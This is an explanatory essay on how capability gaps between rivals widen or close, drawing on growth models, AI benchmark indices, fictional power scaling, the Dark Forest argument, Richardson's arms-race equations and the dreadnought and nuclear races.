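# How a Small Capability Gap Between Rivals Can Grow Into a Large One

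## What a capability gap is and when it grows

A capability gap is the difference between what two rivals can do. Companies, armies, species and artificial intelligence (AI) developers all compete partly by improving themselves, and one rival is usually a little ahead. The other may catch up, or the lead may last for decades. Occasionally the lead grows until the contest is effectively over. Economists have studied these gaps as growth and convergence between countries, biologists as selection between replicating molecules, and political scientists as arms races. More recently, the same ideas have been applied to AI, where existing systems now contribute to the research that produces better ones.

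Capability here means how well, or how much, a rival can do something that matters in the competition, such as the income a country produces or the length of the programming tasks an AI model can finish. The leader in a capability is the rival that is ahead, and the follower is the one behind. A rival can lead in one capability and follow in another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark (a standard set of test questions) than their overall level predicted. On GeoBench, which mixes images and text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

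### Difference, ratio and time lag

There are three common ways to measure a gap. The absolute difference is the leader's level minus the follower's. The ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a given level after the leader has reached it.

A gap can grow by one of these measures while staying the same by another. In Oxford University's *Global income inequality down in relative terms, up in absolute sums*, the economist Finn Tarp compares two people in Vietnam in 1986 with incomes of $1 and $10 a day. After thirty years of growth, their incomes are $8 and $80. The difference has grown from $9 to $72, but the ratio is still ten to one. If both incomes doubled every ten years, the time lag is also unchanged, with the poorer person about 33 years behind in both 1986 and 2016.

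World incomes show the same split. Tarp and his co-authors found that the Gini coefficient, a relative measure that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from 0.739 in 1975 to 0.631 in 2010, while its absolute version rose steeply. Milanovic (2024), in *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020*, likewise finds that inequality has fallen, mostly because Chinese and other Asian incomes grew, while absolute differences have widened over thirty years. Whether the world's rich and poor are drawing together or apart therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in relative or absolute terms.

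A gap can also look small as a ratio but large as a time lag. *S-time-distance* (2018), which proposes routinely reporting time lags alongside ordinary comparisons, uses life expectancy in the European Union as an example. The difference between women and men is less than 7 percent, but the lag is 26 years. Life expectancy rises so slowly that even a small shortfall takes decades to make up.

A follower's lag can be measured backward or forward in time. The backward-looking lag, in the terms of scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it is a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long to get from its present level to the leader's as the leader did.

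Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the measure of catch-up time, which is the number of months a leader could halt and still stay ahead. Gan models two countries that agree to pause their AI development for two years. The absolute gap between them stays the same, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 because the supply of computing hardware keeps growing, so a follower that broke the agreement would advance faster. The numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates, but the mechanism is more general. Growth in hardware can make a gap easier to close even when its size hasn't changed.

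### Escalation and divergence

Rivals diverge when the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises, and converge when it falls. The ratio is a better measure here than the absolute difference, which rises whenever both rivals grow in proportion, as the two Vietnamese incomes did.

Escalation is a rise in all the rivals' capabilities caused by their competition. Two states that each triple their missile forces in response to one another have escalated a great deal without diverging. Escalation is easy to mistake for divergence because a fierce contest produces impressive numbers on both sides, which can look like a widening gap.

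Recent AI models have become more capable while the gaps between them have shrunk. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with the ones they replace, capability by capability, and finds that developers improve more where they lag. It also uses a regression to separate the effect of a developer's own weakness from that of its best rival's strength. After allowing for each developer's usual level in each capability, a one-unit weakness in the old model shrinks to about 0.36 units in the new one, while the rival's strength has no detectable effect (−0.08, standard error 0.12). The convergence is clear, but it is much less clear that rivalry causes the improvement, because weaker models may simply have more easy gains left.

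### Two equal rivals, one slightly ahead

Whether a ratio rises depends on one comparison. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, write it down for two competing populations. With A for the leader's level, B for the follower's, and r for the growth rate of each (growth as a proportion of the present level), it reads:

d(A/B)/dt = (r_A − r_B) × A/B

Measured as a ratio, the gap between a leader and a follower widens exactly when the leader grows faster in percentage terms. If a leader at 200 units adds 10 a month and a follower at 100 adds 6, the ratio shrinks even though the difference between them grows by 4 units a month.

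If the rivals are identical except that one started slightly higher, their growth rates can differ only if growth depends on the level already reached. Economists measure this dependence with an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the speed of improvement that follows a one-percent change in the level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this elasticity shapes growth when outside inputs stay fixed. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as the level rises, and growth is slower than exponential. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

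When the elasticity is above zero, a higher level of capability brings faster improvement, so capability is to some degree self-reinforcing. But otherwise equal rivals diverge only if the elasticity is above one, meaning that one percent more capability brings more than one percent more improvement.

Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, use a formula that covers all of these cases:

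dA/dt = k × A^q

Here q is the elasticity and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. If k is 1 for both rivals, and the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.9, their starting ratio is 1.11.

With q = 1/2, growth is slower than exponential. By time 10 the leader is at 36 and the follower at 35.4, so the ratio has shrunk to 1.02, and it keeps approaching 1. With q = 1, both rivals grow about 22,000-fold over the same period, and the ratio is still 1.11.

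With q = 2, the equation becomes dA/dt = A², which is called hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by A² shows that 1/A falls by 1 per unit of time. The leader's 1/A starts at 1 and reaches zero at time 1, when A is formally infinite. The follower's 1/A starts at 1.11 and reaches zero at time 1.11.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Absolute difference | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
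| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.11 |

In this example, the follower never slows down, and it reaches each level 0.11 time units after the leader does. The lag is also constant under the other two growth laws, and the absolute difference rises under all three, but the ratio behaves differently under each.

The example gives both rivals the same k, but the growth laws also differ when the follower's k is higher. Suppose it is 5 percent higher. Under exponential growth, the follower overtakes the leader at about time 2.1, and the ratio between them then grows without limit. With q = 1/2, it overtakes at about the same time, but its advantage levels off at a ratio of 1.10. Under hyperbolic growth, it never overtakes, because the leader's level runs to infinity first. *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian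 Replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) gives the date when this happens as 1 divided by the product of k and the starting level, which is time 1 for the leader and about 1.06 for the improved follower. Starting from 0.9, the follower would need a k more than 11 percent higher than the leader's to win. Karev and Koonin repeat biologists' names for these outcomes: "survival of everybody" for slower than exponential growth, survival of the fittest for exponential growth, and "survival of the common" for hyperbolic growth, where a head start can outweigh a higher k.

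When capability doubles at a steady pace and two rivals follow the same path, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2^(lag / doubling time). According to scaling01, AI models' time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. At that pace, a seven-month lag gives a ratio of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If the doubling time were one month, the same lag would give a ratio of 2^7, or 128.

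No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last rows of the table above need some caution. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change as growth proceeds, because data, computing power or human judgement may run short. The ratio between the rivals rises while growth accelerates, but it shrinks when growth slows, because the follower is still only one lag behind. If both rivals face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it a little later. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes this outcome for national economies that reach the limits of technology, except where the leader has used its time in front to take resources that the follower cannot get back.

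### Putting capability on a scale

All of this arithmetic requires a number for capability, and AI capability is harder to put a number on than income. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) explains that no single benchmark is enough, because none covers every model and benchmarks drop out of use once the best models score close to full marks. Researchers therefore estimate one number per model from its results on many tests.

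The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully capture a model.

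The predictions depend only on capability minus difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ratios of capability scores are meaningless for the same reason that 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C: a ratio needs a scale on which zero means none of the thing being measured. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of one particular benchmark. On that original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version, which gives a ratio of 1.46 or 1.35. The published index, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which gives a ratio of 1.15.

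Time horizons have a true zero, since a task can take zero minutes. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their estimates, a lead of 0.2 points corresponds to a time horizon about twice as long, whether the models are weak or strong. If two rivals stay 0.2 points apart, the ratio of their time horizons therefore stays constant, but the difference in hours grows as both improve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how the ECI, unlike time horizons, is not tied to any outside quantity, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

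In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds a scale that measures AI ability in bits, starting from zero. Test-takers have to find the pattern behind a sequence, and an item's difficulty reflects how large a search its solution would take. Each additional bit doubles that search. A model at 110 bits is thus 10 percent ahead of a model at 100 bits in ability, but about a thousand times ahead in the size of the search its problems would take. The scale's true zero makes a ratio well defined but doesn't determine which ratio matters.

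Formal models of AI progress usually track something with a natural zero, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Such measures can miss gains in what systems are able to do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same tasks with less computing power or data, from capability improvements, which let it do tasks that earlier systems could not. A tenfold efficiency improvement is easy to define, but there is no agreed definition of a tenfold capability improvement.

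The time lag requires the fewest assumptions about the scale. Observers only need to be able to tell when the follower has reached a level the leader reached earlier, and any rescaling that keeps the order of the models leaves the lag unchanged. That makes it a convenient measure for AI. But relying on it alone can be misleading. In the hyperbolic example, the lag stayed at 0.11 while the ratio rose from 1.11 to 12.1.

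### What the growth laws leave out

In the growth laws, each rival grows independently of the others, and Forethought starts from the same assumption. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate and one is eight times the size of the other, it stays eight times the size. Under hyperbolic growth, the larger one pulls ahead until it produces nearly everything. Trade complicates this because countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy. A country with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the countries producing the other 75 percent if they traded among themselves.

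It remains to explain what pushes the elasticity above 1 and keeps it there, in a laboratory or in a business. Rivals also watch, learn from and copy one another, and it is not obvious in advance whether this helps the leader or the follower more. We also need to know how large a lead must be to change who wins, because a large ratio does not always matter. A state with a tenth of its rival's warheads may still deter an attack, while a lead of a few percent can be enough in a winner-take-all market.

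## Power scaling in fiction and what it gets right

Fans of adventure stories often argue about who would win a fight, and power scaling means settling these arguments by ranking the characters on one scale of strength. Power creep is what happens when each new opponent in a series, or each new release of a game, is stronger than the last. A company that sells cards for a game to people who already own the old ones has a reason to make the new ones slightly stronger. Players who buy every release stay level with one another, while the old cards gradually become too weak to win with.

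Akira Toriyama's Japanese comic *Dragon Ball* is the standard example, because its characters read each other's strength as a number. The hero, Goku, belongs to a fighting species called the Saiyans. Invaders from space measure him with a device on which an ordinary farmer scores 5. The comic stops giving figures soon after the tyrant Frieza claims a level above one million. The figures for the rest of the fight with Frieza come from a 1996 databook, which the fan reference site Kanzenshuu translates with commentary on its page *Databook Battle Powers*.

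Fans infer a figure where none exists. Kanzenshuu's *Battle Powers in the Manga* places a fighter called Recoome between 30,000 and 60,000, because he beat Vegeta, who was at 30,000, and lost to Goku, whom another character then put at 60,000. This works only if the stronger fighter always wins.

The table compares Goku with his main opponents. His peak level includes any temporary boost he used.

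| Opponent | Opponent's level | Goku's ordinary level | Goku's peak level | Peak ÷ opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raditz | 1,500 | 416 | 924 | 0.6 |
| Nappa | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 4.0 |
| Vegeta | 18,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 1.8 |
| Ginyu | 120,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 | 1.5 |
| Frieza | 120 million | 3 million | 150 million | 1.25 |

From Raditz to Frieza, the opponents' level rises 80,000-fold, but the ratio in the last column stays between 0.6 and 4, so the two sides escalate with little lasting divergence. Small advantages still decide fights. TheGamer's ranking of the characters points out that Nappa is only 500 points above Goku's ally Piccolo, yet he defeats one defender of Earth after another until Goku arrives.

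### How the fighters get stronger

On the six-day flight to the planet Namek, Goku trains under artificial gravity that eventually reaches 100 times Earth's, and his power level rises from 8,000 to 90,000. This is the closest the story comes to self-reinforcement, because a stronger body tolerates heavier gravity, which allows harder training. The story gives only the levels before and after, so we can't tell whether the effect is strong enough to make equal rivals diverge.

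In Dragon Ball, the Kaiō-Ken technique multiplies a fighter's strength for a short time but strains the body. At a power level of 8,000, a fourfold boost leaves Goku almost paralysed, but at 90,000 he can endure a tenfold one. His ordinary level has risen 11-fold, while the highest level he can reach has risen 28-fold, from 32,000 to 900,000. The later Super Saiyan transformation multiplies his strength by 50. Each multiplier is a single jump, though, and doesn't make the next improvement come any faster.

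Other gains are reactions to a rival. A Saiyan who recovers from near-death comes back stronger. Vegeta's power level rises from 18,000 to 24,000 after his defeat on Earth and to about 30,000 after a second beating, and Kanzenshuu's *Dragonball's Battle Powers* lists him at 250,000 after a third. Goku goes from 90,000 to 3 million in a healing tank. This rule helps followers catch up because only the loser gains strength. The Super Saiyan transformation is also a reaction. Goku first achieves it in anger when Frieza kills his friend Krillin.

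### The Lensman arms race

E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, which began as magazine serials in 1937, follow an arms race between two interstellar powers, the Galactic Patrol and a vast criminal empire called Boskone. At first Boskone's ships have a power source that the Patrol can't match, so the Patrol builds a ship to capture one of them and learn how the power source works. Once both sides have the secret, each looks for a weapon that the other's defences can't stop. The Patrol crushes an enemy base between two planets, and later focuses the Sun's output into a beam. Readers now call any contest like this a "Lensman arms race".

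In formal models of arms races, each side's effort depends on what the other has. Very little in the novels is self-reinforcing, since a bigger beam doesn't help engineers invent the next one. A new weapon wins a battle, then loses its advantage when the enemy copies or counters it. The war finally ends through a different capability, the mental powers of five children bred by the Arisians, an ancient species that secretly guides the Patrol. The enemy cannot counter these powers, and fleets no longer matter much.

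### The Dark Forest argument

In the Lensman novels, both sides have time to respond. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, published in Chinese in 2008, considers rivals who may not get that chance. Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, has a retired scientist state two axioms and name two further concepts, which she leaves the hero to work out. Together they give four premises:

1. Survival is a civilisation's first need.
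2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed.
3. No civilisation can verify another's intentions. Friendly and hostile civilisations can send the same message, and each must also worry about what the other suspects. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weaker civilisation may suddenly overtake a stronger one, through what Liu calls a technological explosion. A lead is therefore no guarantee of safety.

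The novel's conclusion is that a civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other that it finds.

Distance strengthens the fourth premise. Suppose a rival 50 light years away doubles its capability every ten years. An attacker sees the rival as it was 50 years ago, and a strike at the speed of light takes another 50 years to arrive. By then the target is about 1,000 times more capable than it looked at launch. This growth makes waiting dangerous, but it also makes the strike more likely to fail.

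In *Dark Forest Theory*, changkun formally reconstructs the argument and shows that the first two premises don't imply the conclusion. If civilisations could verify each other's intentions, enforce treaties or defend themselves easily, they could keep the peace even with finite resources. The second premise plays no part in the mathematics.

The model considers two civilisations that have found each other. Let q be the probability that a strike succeeds, r the probability that the other side strikes, M the loss from extinction and K the cost of striking. A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is r × q × M. One that strikes first dies if its own strike fails and the retaliation succeeds, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × q × M, plus K. Striking first is better when:

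r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

If extinction is bad enough, the last term is negligible and the threshold is 1 − q. When strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, a civilisation should strike if it puts the chance of an attack above 10 percent. When they succeed 30 percent of the time, the threshold is 70 percent. Caring more about survival doesn't lower the threshold further, because a failed strike also risks extinction.

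In the novel, the chain of suspicion pushes r towards 100 percent, but the premises don't imply that fear escalates this way. Suppose 10 percent of civilisations will attack in any case. If the others are as likely to attack as they are to expect an attack, r rises to 19 percent, then 27 percent, and eventually approaches 100. But if strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, peaceful civilisations that follow the rule above strike only when r exceeds 30 percent. Because r starts at 10 percent, none of them strikes, and r stays at 10 percent.

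Both sides could still attack in this example, since each should strike if it expects the other to. Restraint is better for both, but striking can be the safer choice for a civilisation that has no idea what a peaceful neighbour will do. If 10 percent of civilisations are hostile, striking is safer whenever strikes succeed more than 45 percent of the time. The argument for striking first therefore fails at the third premise, because not knowing a rival's intentions is different from expecting an attack. The argument also needs the premise that strikes usually succeed.

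The case for hiding is stronger, because as long as some civilisations are hostile, being discovered is dangerous whatever the peaceful ones do. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) similarly distinguishes having reason to fear a genocidal attacker from having reason to become one. He also doubts that hiding would work, because an advanced civilisation could search the sky with powerful telescopes.

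The size of the capability gap also affects whether the leader attacks. In one of changkun's simulations, civilisations arise at different times and grow. Even those that aren't hostile strike 68 percent of the civilisations they find that are at least five times weaker, but only 1 percent of their equals, because an attack on a much weaker rival nearly always succeeds and the retaliation is weak. Sudden technological jumps raise the typical share of discovered civilisations that peaceful ones strike from 18 to 36 percent. The universe is invented, and the results depend on strikes using almost no resources. When changkun made strikes use 100 times more, that share fell to 1 percent. Still, the results suggest that a leader is most tempted to attack when its lead is large, which also bears on preventive wars between real states.

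The two-player game leaves out other civilisations. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculates how these strangers affect the choice to strike. They might attack the striker, destroy its enemy for it, or protect it if it holds back. In one example, a civilisation faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that a stranger intervenes is at most 44.5 percent. Above that, the better choice depends on what the strangers are likely to do. Over 200 further steps, the limit falls to 3.9 percent. The only exception Dam allows is a civilisation that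 knows every alternative would destroy it.

Liu's plot also depends on third parties. The hero stops a far more advanced invader by threatening to reveal its location to the rest of the universe, so the capability gap doesn't decide the outcome.

### Where the metaphor holds and where it misleads

Fiction is good at showing how one multiplier can make earlier differences irrelevant. Before his transformation, Goku has a power level of 3 million and Frieza has 120 million, a ratio of 40 to 1. The transformation multiplies Goku's strength by 50, which puts him 25 percent ahead. Any Saiyan above 2.4 million could beat Frieza with the transformation, but would need more than 120 million without it. A multiplier changes the order only while some rivals lack it, so if Frieza had the same one, his 40 to 1 lead would return.

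In *Dragon Ball*, rivals usually can't copy each other's advances, because most belong to one fighter's body or bloodline. One exception is when Vegeta learns the Earthlings' trick of raising and lowering their strength at will. The Lensman novels are more realistic, since the two sides stay close by capturing and imitating each other's advances.

A single number also leaves out a lot. Gurd is physically the weakest member of his squad, but he paralyses two stronger opponents with his psychic powers. When Ginyu steals Goku's body, which had just reached a power level of 180,000, he reaches only 23,000 because he doesn't know how to use it. Some real abilities can't be put in a single ranking either.

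A more serious problem is that the author decides how close the fights are. Toriyama's favourite tournament match was between fighters whose ability was "almost exactly equal". The numbers often follow from the plot too. Kanzenshuu reasons that the Super Saiyan multiplier must be above 40, because Goku lost to a half-power Frieza with a 20-fold boost, then beat a full-power Frieza as a Super Saiyan. Toriyama later said that a multiplier of 50 seemed rather large and that he had imagined something closer to ten. According to the databook, gains from recovery became small after Frieza, so the heroes turned to transformations and fusions instead. An author can supply a new way of catching up when an old one stops working, but a real rival who has fallen behind may not find one.

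Readers also see mainly the rivals who kept up. Each new villain is about as strong as the plot requires, so Goku always seems to have a near equal. The power level of his old training partner Krillin also rises, from 206 to 1,770 and then to 13,000, but over the same period Goku goes from 2 times Krillin's level to 4.5 times and then 6.9 times. By the end of the fight with Frieza, Goku's level is more than 11,000 times Krillin's last listed one.

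## Arms races: when each rival reacts to the other

Rivals may stay close in strength because each responds to what the other has. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began expressing this idea in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, and published the result in 1919. Much of the later research on arms races either builds on his model or challenges it.

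### Richardson's equations

If x and y are the arms levels of two countries, the model reads:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a country's arms grow. The term ay is the first country's reaction to the second country's arms, and a is the strength of that reaction. The term mx is the drag from the cost and fatigue of keeping up the first country's own arms. The constant g stands for grievance, or the arming the first country would do even if neither side had weapons. A negative g stands for goodwill. In the second equation, b, n and h play the same roles for the second country. Nobody in the model makes a decision. Richardson described the model as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", according to economist Ron Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020).

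Suppose the second country permanently adds 100 units of arms. The first country adds 100 × a/m units before its own fatigue balances the new threat. The second country then responds by adding b/n times that amount, or 100 × ab/(mn) units. If mn is greater than ab, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the countries settle into a balance. If ab is greater than mn, each round is larger and their arms grow without limit.

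*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, points out that goodwill doesn't rule out a runaway race. Suppose each country's reaction to the other's arms (a and b) is 0.3, the restraint from the burden of its own arms (m and n) is 0.2, and its grievance (g and h) is −10, where a negative value means goodwill. Two countries with exactly 100 units of arms each would stay there, but they would race upwards if both went slightly above 100 and disarm if both went slightly below it. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness, meaning a high value of a or b rather than of g or h.

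### Why reaction closes the gap

When the two countries have the same coefficients (a = b and m = n), adding the equations gives the total, and subtracting them gives the difference:

d(x + y)/dt = (a − m)(x + y) + g + h

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + m)(x − y) + g − h

Without grievances, the total grows at rate a − m, but the difference shrinks at rate a + m. For example, if a is 0.3 and m is 0.2 per year, a leader with 110 units initially adds 0.3 × 90 − 0.2 × 110 = 5 units a year. A follower with 90 units initially adds 0.3 × 110 − 0.2 × 90 = 15, because it faces the bigger threat and carries the lighter burden. After five years, the total has grown from 200 to about 330 and the difference has shrunk from 20 to 1.6. The rivals are then at about 166 and 164, and their ratio has fallen from 1.22 to 1.01.

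Mutual reaction therefore makes the rivals escalate without diverging. Even the absolute difference between them shrinks, whether or not the race is stable, because a + m is positive in both cases.

Adding rivals makes escalation more likely, but the difference between any two of them still shrinks at rate a + m. Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable race even if each pair on its own would be stable. With a at 0.15 and m at 0.2, a race between two countries would settle down, but a race among three would escalate because each country reacts to two others.

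*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction delay to an extended version of the model and finds that a stable balance can give way to cycles once the delay passes a critical length. Delay also affects which country is ahead. In the example with 110 and 90 units, suppose each country responds to what its rival had two years earlier, and that both had held steady until then. The follower keeps responding to a lead that has mostly disappeared, so it overtakes the leader in the third year. The lead then alternates between them, by smaller and smaller margins.

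### What can keep the gap open

Unequal grievances maintain a gap only in absolute terms. If g is 10 units a year higher than h in the same example, the difference settles at 10/(a + m), or 20 units. Since the total keeps growing, the ratio still approaches 1.

Unequal reactions have a more lasting effect. Suppose two countries both have a fatigue rate of 0.2, but one reacts four times as strongly as the other (a = 0.6, b = 0.15). The long-run ratio of their arms is the square root of a/b, so the stronger reactor ends up with twice the other's arms, regardless of which country starts ahead or by how much. If it starts behind, at 90 against 110, it leads by 250 to 130 after five years. The divergence is limited, because the ratio levels off at 2.

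Unequal resources have a similar effect if they make arms a heavier burden for the poorer country. If both countries have a reaction strength of 0.3, but the fatigue rate is 0.1 for the richer country and 0.3 for the poorer one, the ratio of the richer country's arms to the poorer country's settles at about 1.4.

One side may also run out of money. In the standard example, if the follower can't go above 120 units, the leader stops at 180, where its fatigue balances the threat. A leader that arms only in reaction to its rival has no reason to keep going once the rival has stopped.

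A runaway gap requires self-reinforcement. Suppose each country's arms also help it make more arms, which adds a term sx to the first equation and sy to the second. If s is 0.6, which is more than a + m, the absolute difference grows from 20 to 33 in five years. But the total grows to more than 6,600, and the ratio falls to 1.01, just as it did before. Self-reinforcement with an elasticity of only 1 adds the same percentage growth to both rivals, so their reactions to each other still pull the ratio toward 1.

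An elasticity above 1 can make the ratio rise, but only if its effect outweighs the reaction. If the term is cx² and the rivals are nearly level, this happens when the growth rate the term contributes, cx, exceeds 2a, which is 60 percent a year in the example. If c is 0.002, the ratio falls toward 1 while both rivals are below about 300 units and rises once both are above that level. An AI system, unlike a battleship, might help design its successor.

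According to Smith, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argue that new military technologies with increasing returns undermine Richardson's approach, because they strengthen whoever already dominates. Brito and Intriligator expect the weaker side to choose a different technology, such as terrorist attacks, instead of competing where it is bound to lose.

### The budgets before 1914

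Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of two alliances, France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that both alliances had the same coefficients and looked only at their combined spending. This total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase rose almost linearly with the level of spending. The slope of that line, which equals a − m, is about 0.73 per year. The line also implies a tipping point of £195 million, below which goodwill would have outweighed fear. Spending in 1909 was only £4 million above that point.

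The fit is impressive, but it is a straight line through four points. It also leaves out the equation for the difference between the rivals, which matters most for the gap. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975) point out that researchers usually test the total and ignore the difference.

The same budgets allow a rough check. If a − m is 0.73, then a + m is at least that large, and the difference between the alliances' budgets should have moved more than halfway towards its resting value every year. Instead, the difference rose from £31 million to £51 million in 1912, then fell to £44 million. As a ratio, the French and Russian lead went from 1.37 to 1.55 and back to 1.36. Both alliances escalated, but they neither converged nor diverged for long. When Wagner and colleagues solved the model in full, they found that it fit Richardson's data, but that a simpler model, in which each side's own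 spending drives its further spending, could also explain the data.

### The dreadnought race

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began a large fleet aimed at Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he thought this ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war and so force Britain to treat it as an equal. At first Britain hardly reacted. Until well after 1906, its naval planners worried more about France and Russia.

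In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier designs obsolete. Britain owned more of the older ships than anyone else, so it lost the most. Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. In Richardson's terms, the two countries' arms levels, x and y, both suddenly fell towards zero. Germany could build dreadnoughts too, so the race began again with Britain only a few ships ahead.

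The table adds up the dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster, more lightly armoured capital ships) that History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* lists year by year. Historians' counts vary depending on which ships they include.

| Year | Britain | Germany | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 7 | 0 | 7 | – |
| 1908 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 1910 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 1912 | 27 | 18 | 9 | 1.5 |
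| 1914 | 38 | 24 | 14 | 1.6 |

Germany raised its building rate to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. During the Navy Scare of 1909, the British suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and their government responded by ordering a massive programme. By 1912, Germany had reached Tirpitz's ratio of two to three on this count, but it got no closer. Britain's lead had nearly tripled in absolute terms since 1908, although it had shrunk as a ratio.

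Under Richardson's equations with equal coefficients, Germany would have drawn level with Britain. Money seems to be the main reason it fell short. Britain passed new taxes in the People's Budget to pay for its ships, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. Germany's political system made new taxes much harder to pass, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned in 1909 after failing to get them through parliament. Germany also had to pay for the largest army in Europe. According to 1914-1918-online, the race was decided almost as soon as it began, and when war came Britain had 45 capital ships in service or under construction to Germany's 26, a ratio of 1.7.

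From 1912, Russia's military expansion led Germany to put its army ahead of its navy, shifting its effort from a race with Britain at sea to one with Russia and France on land. Germany's total defence budget rose 40 percent in 1913, according to Richardson's figures, though anyone counting only battleships would have thought the country was exhausted.

### The nuclear race

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. The American stockpile was still many times larger after the Soviet test, but the ratio between the two later fell.

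The warhead counts up to 1965 come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Its American figures are somewhat high, since the one for 1965 exceeds the official peak of 31,255. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) dates that peak to 1967. The American figure for 1990 is official and comes from NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). All the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

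| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 234 | 235 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 364 | 74 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 2,857 | 15 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 18,829 | 13 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 25,853 | 5.2 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 14,365 | 2.2 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 8,464 | 1.4 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 | −15,608 | 0.6 |

The gap widened by two of the three measures and narrowed by the other. The absolute difference grew about a hundredfold between 1949 and 1965, while the ratio fell from 235 to about 5. Most of that fall came early, and from 1953 to 1960 the ratio stayed between about 10 and 15. The time lag got longer. The Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States, passed 1,000 warheads seven years after, and passed 20,000 more than fifteen years after. The American stockpile stopped growing in the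 1960s, which allowed the Soviet Union to catch up and, in the late 1970s, move ahead.

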